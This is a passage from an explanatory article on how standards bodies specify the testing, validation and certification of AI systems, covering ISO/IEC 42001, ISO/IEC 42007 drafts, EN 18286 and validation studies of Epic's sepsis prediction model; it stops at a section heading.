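# Transparent validation of AI systems: how standards specify testing and certification

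## Standards, test schemes and the bodies that write them

Validating an artificial intelligence (AI) system roughly means checking that it is fit for the use its provider intends. Validation is transparent to the extent that outsiders can see what the tester did and check the result. Standards bodies are now writing rules on how to run the tests, who may run them, and what certifiers may claim in a certificate. Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), descends from a list of terms for certifying ordinary manufactured goods.

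Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which contains the drafting rules, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). Under the rules of procedure in Part 1, consensus requires general agreement, though not unanimity, without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee's leaders judge whether consensus has been reached. Objectors have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they cannot veto a decision.

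### The bodies

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, ISO covers most other sectors, and the two work together on information technology through a joint technical committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, and is responsible for the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI systems.

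ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment (CASCO) writes the general rules for people who test, inspect, certify or accredit, whatever the product. SC 42 and CASCO share a working group for ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems. According to *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), ISO/IEC 42007 was a draft International Standard in October 2026, with comments open until 3 November.

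In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts standards to support the European Union's AI Act. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported in 2026 that the first of these, on quality management at providers of high-risk systems, came out in July that year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has no official certification. In April 2026, NIST issued a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes standards through its own process.

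ISO writes standards but leaves inspecting companies and awarding certificates to private certification bodies. The term "ISO-certified" is loose because it means that another organisation has checked a company or product against an ISO standard.

### How to read a standard

Much of a standard's meaning depends on its auxiliary verbs. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that a user has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature. IEEE uses the verbs in much the same way, according to the copy of its style manual in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*. If a standard reads "the provider should publish the test data", a provider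 that publishes nothing still conforms, but it would not if the sentence used "shall".

ISO and IEC allow a standard to include a requirement only if it can be verified. They rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they do not let a committee specify a product's lifetime unless a known test can confirm the figure in a reasonably short time. They also prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design. For example, a table has to pass stability and strength tests, but the manufacturer chooses the number of legs. This leaves designers free, though ISO and IEC acknowledge that it can make testing complicated, slow and expensive.

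AI committees have to deal with the verifiability rule early. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a working draft of the future ISO/IEC 42007, listed 25 properties that a scheme might assess, including explainability and truthfulness. A drafting note warned that a property nobody could state as a requirement would probably have to be removed because it could not be assessed.

Standards also separate normative text, which sets the scope and provisions, from informative text, which gives explanation or background. Introductions, notes and examples are informative. An annex can be either and must be labelled as one or the other. A product cannot fail a test that appears only in an informative annex, unless a contract or scheme makes the test compulsory. Normative text can include recommendations as well as requirements, so not all of it is compulsory. The draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067,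 a guide to assessment schemes, never uses "shall" because it gives only guidelines (ISO/IEC, 2025). It sets no requirements that anyone could fail to meet, so a claim of certification to it would be meaningless.

The type of document sets a further limit on what it can demand:

- An International Standard is the full product, with the widest agreement behind it.
- A technical specification may also contain requirements. Committees publish one when the subject is still developing or support for a full standard is missing, and competing specifications on the same subject can coexist.
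- A technical report is information only, such as survey results or the reasons behind a requirement in another document. It may not contain requirements, recommendations or even permissions.

CEN/CLC/TR 17894, JTC 21's 2024 document on the conformity assessment of AI, is a technical report, so assessors can draw on it but cannot certify a product against it.

### From proposal to publication

An International Standard passes through a fixed sequence of drafts. The votes that count most come from participating members, the national bodies that have committed to active work in the committee.

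| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Members vote, normally for 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members voting have to approve, and at least four or five have to supply experts. |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts write a first text. |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the committee responds to every comment. |
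| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (ISO) or committee draft for vote (IEC) | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks. The draft passes with two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | A six-week vote with the same majorities. |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks. |

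Under the ISO/IEC procedures, a chair can skip the committee stage, and a draft that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. An enquiry draft can still change a good deal, but a final draft is close to settled because it is closed to technical changes.

The revision of ISO/IEC 17067 shows how long it can take to revise a standard. Voting on the ballot version, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), ran from 1 August to 24 October 2025. Its cover carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication, and the catalogue entry for the European edition gives a forecast date of March 2027. Until the revision is published, the 2013 edition remains current, and it covers only the certification of products, processes and services.

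A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically, although a committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing results on a proposed test does not count towards the limit, which is sensible if the committee wants test methods that work in more than one laboratory. A first edition can stand for up to five years before its review is due. Committees can start a revision whenever they like, which is an advantage over a statute, but three years of drafting is also slow compared with AI development. These timescales are relevant to a common argument for standards over legislation. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that rigid regimes such as the AI Act struggle to keep pace with the technology, whereas standards gave his company structure.

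### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO and IEC documents are not binding by themselves. An obligation to follow one comes from a law or contract that refers to it. Committees write the technical content, and the ISO/IEC drafting rules forbid them to add legal or contractual terms.

The European route through law is the most formal. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) describe it in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. The European Commission sends a request that names the legal provisions the standard should support. JTC 21 drafts the text, with an annex that maps its requirements to those provisions, and consultants appointed by the Commission examine the mapping. National bodies comment and vote. The standard takes legal effect only when the EU's Official Journal cites it. A provider that follows it then gains a presumption of conformity with the matching parts of the law.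 The Commission had not yet recognized the July 2026 quality management standard when CEPA's article appeared.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade adds some weight to international standards by giving them a special status. Buyers add more, because a public agency or a company can make conformity a condition of purchase, leaving a supplier who wants the contract little choice. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates to the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001, and CEPA attributes this to demand from nervous corporate customers. This pressure is harder on small vendors, who may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

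### The steps of conformity assessment

ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. The object of conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to, such as a product, a process, a claim or an organisation. A conformity assessment scheme is the set of rules that describes the object, identifies the requirements and provides the method for assessing it. The scheme owner is the person or organisation responsible for those rules.

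For example, an association of retailers might own a scheme for electric kettles. The scheme's rules would describe the object (a named model), state the requirements (the kettle switches itself off once the water boils, and the handle stays below a given temperature) and set out how to check them. A manufacturer would apply to a certification body that works under the scheme.

The first step is *selection*, in which the certification body plans the work and obtains samples. The ISO/IEC draft of 17067 advises scheme owners to specify who may take samples and how. This matters because ten kettles that an inspector pulls at random from a warehouse are better evidence about production than ten that the manufacturer picked out.

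*Determination* is the gathering of evidence. A laboratory boils the kettles, times the cut-out and measures the handle. Testing suits a kettle, but determination also includes inspection and audit, and the certification body might audit the factory as well. The laboratory can report only its measurements, or it can apply a decision rule, which states how to account for uncertainty, and report a pass or a fail. Either way, its findings apply only to the kettles it tested. Where software or AI runs the whole test, the draft treats the people who made the tool, or who are responsible for its use, as performing the assessment.

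The next step is *review*, in which someone at the certification body checks that the laboratory tested the right model by the scheme's method and that the results are adequate. The body then makes its *decision* on whether the evidence demonstrates fulfilment of the requirements. One person can do both. The draft calls the decision the defining activity of conformity assessment, so a test result alone does not establish whether the product conforms.

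If the decision is favourable, the body issues a statement of conformity, a step called *attestation*. In this case, the statement consists of a certificate and a licence to print the scheme's mark on the box. It can cover every kettle of that model, including the thousands that nobody tested, which makes it a much wider claim than the laboratory made. Its reliability depends on how closely the samples resemble the rest of the production. The certificate does not by itself give a buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

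After a kettle is certified, its manufacturer may be tempted to switch to a cheaper thermostat. *Surveillance* means repeating the assessment to keep the statement valid. For example, the certification body might buy kettles from shops each year and send them to the laboratory. If they fail, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The draft advises enough surveillance to counteract any incentive to stop meeting the requirements, but no more than the assurance is worth. Some schemes instead set an expiry date, after which the manufacturer has to apply again.

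The name of an attestation depends on who makes it. When a manufacturer attests to its own kettle, the first-party attestation is called a declaration. A retailer that tests the kettle before stocking it acts as a second party, because it has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC 17000 defines certification as "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment". A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. An outside consultant who acts on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party.

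Accreditation is third-party attestation that a laboratory or certification body has given a "formal demonstration of its competence, impartiality and consistent operation". In the kettle example, an accreditation body would assess the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and the certification body against ISO/IEC 17065, but would not certify the kettle. In January 2026, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution to certify organisations to the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001. A reference to a standard for assessors does not prove accreditation, however. The 2024 ISO/IEC working draft also accepted peer assessment, or a laboratory's own declaration that it meets ISO/IEC 17025.

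The amount of detail in a scheme's written rules affects how useful its certificates are. By the reasoning in the ISO/IEC draft, every conformity assessment follows a scheme, even if the rules are only oral. Loose rules make a scheme widely usable, but two certification bodies may then do quite different work and issue certificates that look the same. Detailed rules make the certificates comparable, but they narrow the scheme and can hold back improvement. Detailed rules suit kettles, because the product changes slowly and the methods for measuring things like handle temperature are well established. The choice is harder for AI. Bisconti and Galisai judge current evaluation practice to be immature, so a scheme that specifies its methods in detail may lock in poor ones.

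## What it means to validate an AI system

"Validation" has several meanings in the documents that AI certification schemes draw on. Engineers use it for a check that a system is fit for its intended purpose, machine-learning developers for a step in tuning a model, and people who assess claims for a judgement that a forecast is plausible. The related word "validity" refers to whether a test measures what its users think it measures. If a certifier writes only "validated" on a certificate, the buyer has to guess which of these the certifier meant.

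### The senses of the word

Validation checks a system against the requirements of a particular use, while verification checks it against the specification its builders worked from. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on evaluating AI, takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management. Suppose a hospital orders software that raises an alert whenever a patient has a fever and a fast pulse. Software that does exactly this passes verification. But if the hospital wanted to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and most of the alerts turn out to be for flu, the same software fails validation. An assessor needs only the specification to verify a system, but as NIST points out, validating it also requires knowing the use case, the context and the user's requirements.

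Machine-learning developers usually split their data into three parts: one to train the model, one (the "validation set") to choose between settings, and one for a final test. Because they pick the version that scores best on the validation set, that score tends to overstate how well it performs on new data. A developer can honestly report a "validation accuracy" of 95% for a system that nobody has tried in its intended use.

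ISO/IEC 17029 (ISO/IEC, 2019), which was reviewed and confirmed in 2025, covers bodies that assess claims, defined as information declared by a client. Under the standard, verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is truthful, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use or outcome is plausible. For example, verification would apply to the claim "our model scored 0.8 on last year's records", and validation to "our model will find more sepsis cases in your hospital". The validator checks whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind the forecast are reasonable, and may rely on simulated evidence.

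Most current uses of ISO/IEC 17029 concern environmental claims, such as greenhouse gas reports, but its introduction lists AI as a possible application and excludes design validation under ISO 9001, which is validation in the engineering sense. The formal definition of validation still refers to requirements for "a specific intended future use", so a reader could easily confuse the two senses. According to ISO/IEC guidelines on validation programmes, a validation statement is normally a one-off with no period of validity, so a buyer has little reason to expect surveillance afterwards.

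Measurement validity is a property of the test. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess the security of an AI system but tests only the model. The results might be perfectly repeatable but would not reflect the system's security, because the test leaves out the infrastructure around the model. NIST also warns that narrowing a concept to make it easier to measure consistently can remove part of what the evaluator wanted to know.

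*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched hospital details such as the make of scanner. Much of the original score came from these differences between the patients and the scanners rather than from skill at reading fractures.

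The committee behind the future ISO/IEC 42007 ran into the same confusion. According to a drafting note in the 2024 ISO/IEC working draft, the standard AI life cycle has a stage named "verification and validation" and a later activity named "continuous validation". The draft also lists validation and verification as conformity assessment activities, alongside testing and auditing, and there the words apply to claims. Under the note, drafters should make clear which sense they mean, and the conformity assessment sense is relevant only if a scheme treats claims about an AI system as a separate object from the system itself. The drafters saw little reason to mention that sense if few schemes would assess both. This seems sensible, because a scheme owner who copied the list as it stands would be asking assessors for "validation" without saying what to validate.

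### Verification and validation analysis in ISO/IEC TS 42119-3

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, uses "verification" and "validation" in the life-cycle sense and notes that its audience and scope differ from those of ISO/IEC 17029. It covers "verification and validation analysis", which consists of formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has some property. One of the draft's examples is an image classifier that should still recognise a dog when the photograph is slightly lighter or darker. The assessor writes three things as constraints: the permitted inputs (α), the arithmetic of the neural network (φ) and the required output, "dog" (β). A solver then looks for a way to satisfy

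Φ = α ∧ φ ∧ ¬β

in other words, a permitted photograph that the network does not label as a dog. If the solver finds one, the assessor has a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every permitted photograph, which is more than testing a sample of them could establish.

Formal verification is difficult to scale to large networks. Verifying a deep neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so some tools analyse a simplified version of the network. These tools do not verify false properties, but they may fail to verify true ones. NIST says that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. A proof also covers only the specified property. If a network is proven to tolerate changes in brightness, validation must still determine whether that tolerance matters for the intended purpose.

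Simulation comes closer to answering that question. The draft recommends it for AI that controls physical machinery, such as self-driving cars, because engineers can test rare or dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Simulation can begin only once there is a prototype, and its results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated road resembles the real one.

Evaluation is the loosest category. It includes benchmarks, error analysis, explainability methods and measures of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). The draft's examples also include cross-validation and the tuning of settings, which belong to the machine-learning sense of validation. Another example is user acceptance testing, although the draft says that this kind of analysis "complements but does not involve testing". NIST, by contrast, treats testing as one method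 of evaluation. A buyer would therefore learn little from a claim that a system was evaluated "in line with 42119-3" unless the claim named the methods, especially as the document offers guidance and does not prescribe one approach for all AI systems.

ISO/IEC referred the draft specification back to the committee after a ballot that closed in September 2025. A revised version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, and a US catalogue still listed it as a draft in August. ISO/IEC had already published Part 2 of the series, on testing AI systems, in November 2025.

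### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then checked the model against past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

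Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) was only 33%, so it missed 1,709 cases, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a flagged patient had a 12% chance of going on to have sepsis. The model also compared poorly with the doctors, since only 7% of all sepsis cases were both caught by the model and not treated promptly with antibiotics.

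Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was over what to count as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Michigan that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US public health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis. But Epic's figure measured how well the model predicted what doctors would recognise and bill for, whereas a hospital buys such a tool to find the patients its doctors are about to miss.

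This makes the case mainly a failure of measurement validity, but the model's performance also depended on the hospital. Later studies of the original model reported AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, which TechTarget covered, put the average at 0.65. The Michigan result was therefore fairly typical, though no single figure describes the model's performance at every hospital.

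In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model and which hospitals can tune on their own patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same encounters, the original had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figures for version 2, from 0.83 to 0.86, were close to these results. The sites still differed a good deal:

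| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column counts patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that period. A hospital in Michigan that copied MetroHealth's alert threshold of 35 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The study may also overstate accuracy, because the alerts were live and may have prompted the antibiotic orders and cultures that then counted as signs of sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis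 rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

The choice of what to count can matter as much as the choice of hospital. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the sepsis model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each stay once, by its highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every hourly prediction. Counting by stay is generous to the model because it uses knowledge of the outcome. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. There were about six false alerts for every true one when counting by stay, and 24 when counting by prediction. The second ratio is probably more informative for a nurse who has to answer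 each alert. Results by prediction also depend on the method, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window.

### Validated for what, for whom, where and in which version

A claim that the Epic sepsis model "is validated" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the purpose, the population and setting, and the version. The purpose matters because predicting what doctors will bill for is not the same as finding cases they would miss. The population and setting matter because of the differences between the four health systems. The version matters because, by Epic's count, 95 organisations were using version 2 in August 2025 while more than 100 still had the original.

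Data from MetroHealth in Cleveland allow a fuller statement. Between October 2023 and October 2024, the hospital used version 2 of the sepsis model, tuned on its own records and set to alert at a score of 35. Of the adults who developed sepsis, the model flagged 60% before they met the clinical criteria, excluding those who met them in the first hour without a blood count. One in five of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This statement is clumsy, but another hospital could use it to judge whether the result is likely to apply to its own patients. The study did not set out to measure deaths, so a claim that the model saves lives would need separate clinical evidence.

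Van Calster and colleagues argue that prediction models are never truly validated, because patients and measurement methods vary from place to place and change over time. A model can become out of date without any change to its code. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated the risk in Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, when it predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 the predicted rate was 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. The AUC showed no steady decline over the decade, so an assessor who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before each deployment and monitoring afterwards. Their wording is perhaps too strong for a standard, because assessors eventually have to reach a decision. A certification scheme can address most of their objection by stating on the certificate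 where and when the evidence was collected.

Readers may also mistake "validated" for "approved". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) notes that people can make this mistake about models for clinical use, when many models that have gone through some form of validation still perform poorly. A validation study can have a bad result, as the one in Michigan did.

### General-purpose models

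The developer of a general-purpose model might object that it cannot name a purpose, population or setting, because its customers will use the same model to review contracts, tutor children and write code. If validation requires a known use and context, as NIST says, it seems nobody can validate such a model.

This is true of the model alone, but not necessarily of the systems that people build with it. A company that sells a contract-review tool can validate it because the company knows who will use it, on which documents, and the consequences of missing a clause. The model's developer can still measure its abilities and verify requirements that apply in every use, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. The 2024 ISO/IEC working draft leaves room for this division of labour. It allows schemes to assess components separately, and a statement of intended use can exclude uses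 the provider does not intend.

The division has drawbacks. NIST notes that a developer understands the model but seldom sees how resellers and end users apply it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. Either may therefore lack information needed for a good test. Every deployment also needs its own study, which a small firm may struggle to afford.

The objection is stronger for a chatbot that is open to the public, because no intermediary company narrows its use. The provider could validate the most common uses individually and publish a list of them, but there would be too many combinations of task and user to test them all, and people would still use the chatbot for things nobody had validated. Hospitals had to check the sepsis model site by site even though it had a single purpose, so a buyer is unlikely to learn much about any particular use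 from a single overall validation of a general-purpose model.

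## Whether a certificate covers the organisation, the system or a claim

Suppose a software company sells banks an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. An assessor could examine how the company manages its AI work, how the assistant performs, or whether the assistant answers 90% of billing questions correctly, as the company claims. These are different objects of conformity assessment, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

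| Object | Standard for the assessors | What a favourable result means | Who decides what counts as good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | The company manages its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires | ISO and IEC for the process, the company for its own objectives |
| Product | ISO/IEC 17065 | The assistant fulfils the scheme's requirements | The scheme owner |
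| Claim | ISO/IEC 17029 | The statement is true, or plausible if it is a forecast | Largely the company, which declares the claim |

The last column matters to a buyer because a company whose assistant is good at billing questions but poor at recognising fraud can ask an assessor to confirm only the claim about billing. Under a product scheme with a requirement on recognising fraud, the company would have to fix the weakness to get the certificate.

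In AI, certification of management systems is more established than certification of products. The American National Standards Institute proposed the future ISO/IEC 42007 in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024). By then certification to ISO/IEC 42001 was well under way, but there was no international guidance on certifying an AI system as a product. The proposal treats AI systems, including subscription services, as a new type of intangible product.

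### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. As CEPA summarises it, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The company lists its chosen controls in a statement of applicability.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, includes clauses from both. Auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls it needs based on its risk assessment, and whether it has achieved its objectives for the system. They can do this without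 running a model. A company can also withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data, if the certification body decides that it can still audit the management system adequately.

A certificate therefore means roughly that an independent body judged that the company's AI management system met ISO/IEC 42001 for the activities in the certificate's scope, with controls that matched the company's risk assessment. It gives no error rate for any model and does not establish that a model refuses dangerous requests or treats groups of people equally. It also does not establish that the company obeys the law, because a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

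The certificate is still some indirect evidence of how the AI system behaves, because a company that tracks incidents and assigns someone to deal with them is probably more likely to find and fix a fault. But a well-run company could know that its assistant gives wrong answers about overdraft fees, record the risk as acceptable and release the assistant anyway.

The rules on advertising follow from this. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must state on the certificate that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars companies from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. They may state on packaging that they have a certified management system if they name the company, the standard and the certification body, and do not imply that the product is certified. By analogy, a software company could write on its website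 "made by a company whose AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001", followed by the certifier's name, but not "ISO 42001-certified assistant".

Some large companies, including AWS, Google and Microsoft, obtained certification for only parts of their AI operations. CEPA points out that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

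A certificate's scope statement defines which parts it covers. A hypothetical one for the banking company reads: "Development and provision of the retail banking assistant at the Dublin office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3." If the company's Lisbon office then launched a mortgage adviser, the certificate would not cover it, even if both products used the same model. ISO/IEC 42006 limits how far a company can narrow the scope to make itself look better, by requiring the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

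A buyer can check a certificate's status and scope with the certification body, which has to disclose them on request except in unusual cases, such as a security concern. The certificate also identifies the version of the statement of applicability, but the version number does not show which controls the company left out, so the buyer has to ask the company for the statement itself.

### Europe's quality management standard

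EN 18286:2026 is also a management system standard, but it is closer to the product. CEN and CENELEC wrote it to support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), so providers that follow it now have a presumption of conformity.

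Europe did not simply use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, in an edition that Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) dates to March 2026, but the "EN" prefix does not make it a harmonised standard under the Act.

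The standards differ most in what they count as success. In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, in iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), defines quality as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A product that customers find slow and irritating could still meet this definition. ISO/IEC 42001 gives the company more freedom to decide what its system should achieve.

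The draft also defines the scope of the quality management system as a set of AI systems plus the boundaries within which the rules apply. The banking company would have to determine which assistants belong to the set, taking account of the intended purpose and legal requirements of each. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compare the two standards on behalf of BSI, the British Standards Institution, which sells certification and training. Their main points are as follows:

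| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Organisations that provide or use AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Design, verification and validation | Requirements on the process, with controls the organisation can select | Requirements for each AI system |
| Data management | Controls the organisation can select | Required procedures |
| Monitoring after release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system on the market |
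| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | No counterpart to the AI Act's duty | Required procedures |

A company that already meets ISO/IEC 42001 has done much of the work, because the two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff competence and documents. Most of the remaining work is on individual systems.

A certificate to EN 18286 would mean that a provider has suitable procedures for making each of its AI systems comply with regulation. An auditor might inspect the test records for the banking assistant as evidence of those procedures, but would not certify the assistant itself. Naderi and colleagues call the quality management system the auditable object and note that the standard is not a procedure for assessing products. They also describe the standard's object as "the regulatory conformity of a defined set of AI systems", which goes a little too far.

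The draft also lets the provider choose the technical method for meeting each essential requirement of the AI Act, such as accuracy or human oversight. The provider can use harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own solution. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of AI fall detectors develops its own approach from a detailed risk assessment. Two providers could therefore test similar detectors in quite different ways and both conform to EN 18286.

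A company whose AI is not high-risk can use the standard too, but may gain less from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for such a company. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% depend on legal duties that the company does not have. They warn that the certified "quality" means almost nothing unless the company declares which requirements it is applying. Quality is defined as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and such a company may have few.

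### The dispute over joint certification

A scheme could require both a management certificate for the company and a certificate for the product, if each provides little information about what the other covers. This idea, called "joint certification", appears in ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), the early working draft of ISO/IEC 42007. The draft dates from June 2024, before the committee had approved the project, and includes a drafting note on the disagreement over the idea.

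Supporters said that the strongest basis for trust in an AI system is to certify both the system as a product and the management system of the organisation that develops, provides or uses it. Including users matters because, for example, each hospital that used the Epic sepsis model had to choose its own alert threshold. A product certificate held by Epic could not show that a hospital chose sensibly, but an audit of the hospital's AI management might catch a careless choice.

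Critics replied that many product schemes already include a management audit, and that a new label would only confuse buyers. A kettle certifier that also audits the factory, for example, still calls the result product certification. The drafters conceded that the name was unimportant, but said that the idea went further than existing practice. Some product schemes accept the manufacturer's management certificate without examining it further, whereas in joint certification the assessors would closely examine the controls from ISO/IEC 42001 while evaluating the product. For the banking assistant, they might check that the company's procedure for handling complaints had actually led to corrections in the assistant.

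A more basic objection was that organisations set their own objectives and assess their own risks, and that these objectives and assessments may fall short of what others would accept. These critics wanted to focus on the AI system. There were also complaints that ISO/IEC 42001 was too prominent in the draft, given Europe's separate requirements under the AI Act. The drafters answered that the guidance also had to serve countries without AI regulations, where the first schemes would probably be voluntary.

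A company's own objectives set no minimum standard, which is a good reason not to accept a management certificate in place of a product certificate. It is a much weaker reason not to require both, because the product scheme would supply the minimum. It is less clear whether the management certificate is worth its cost. A factory audit helps with kettles because the laboratory tests only a few of them, and poor production could make the others worse. Copies of a program are normally identical, so an audit adds little assurance about untested copies. It is more useful for judging how the company will handle complaints, monitoring and later versions. A scheme for software that rarely changes could reasonably omit the audit.

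Holding both certificates proves very little if the banking company's management certificate covers only its Dublin office and the Lisbon office built the product. A joint scheme would also need to require that the management certificate cover the team responsible for the certified product.

A draft of ISO/IEC 42007 went out for public comment in August 2026. DIN Media's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) lists it at 24 pages, against 38 for the working draft. The stated scope has not changed since 2024, but the catalogue entries do not show whether the draft still includes joint certification. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, which supplies the project's manager, expects publication in late 2027. Until then, the 2024 text is best read as a record of the options and arguments, not as the committee's position.

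### Describing the system

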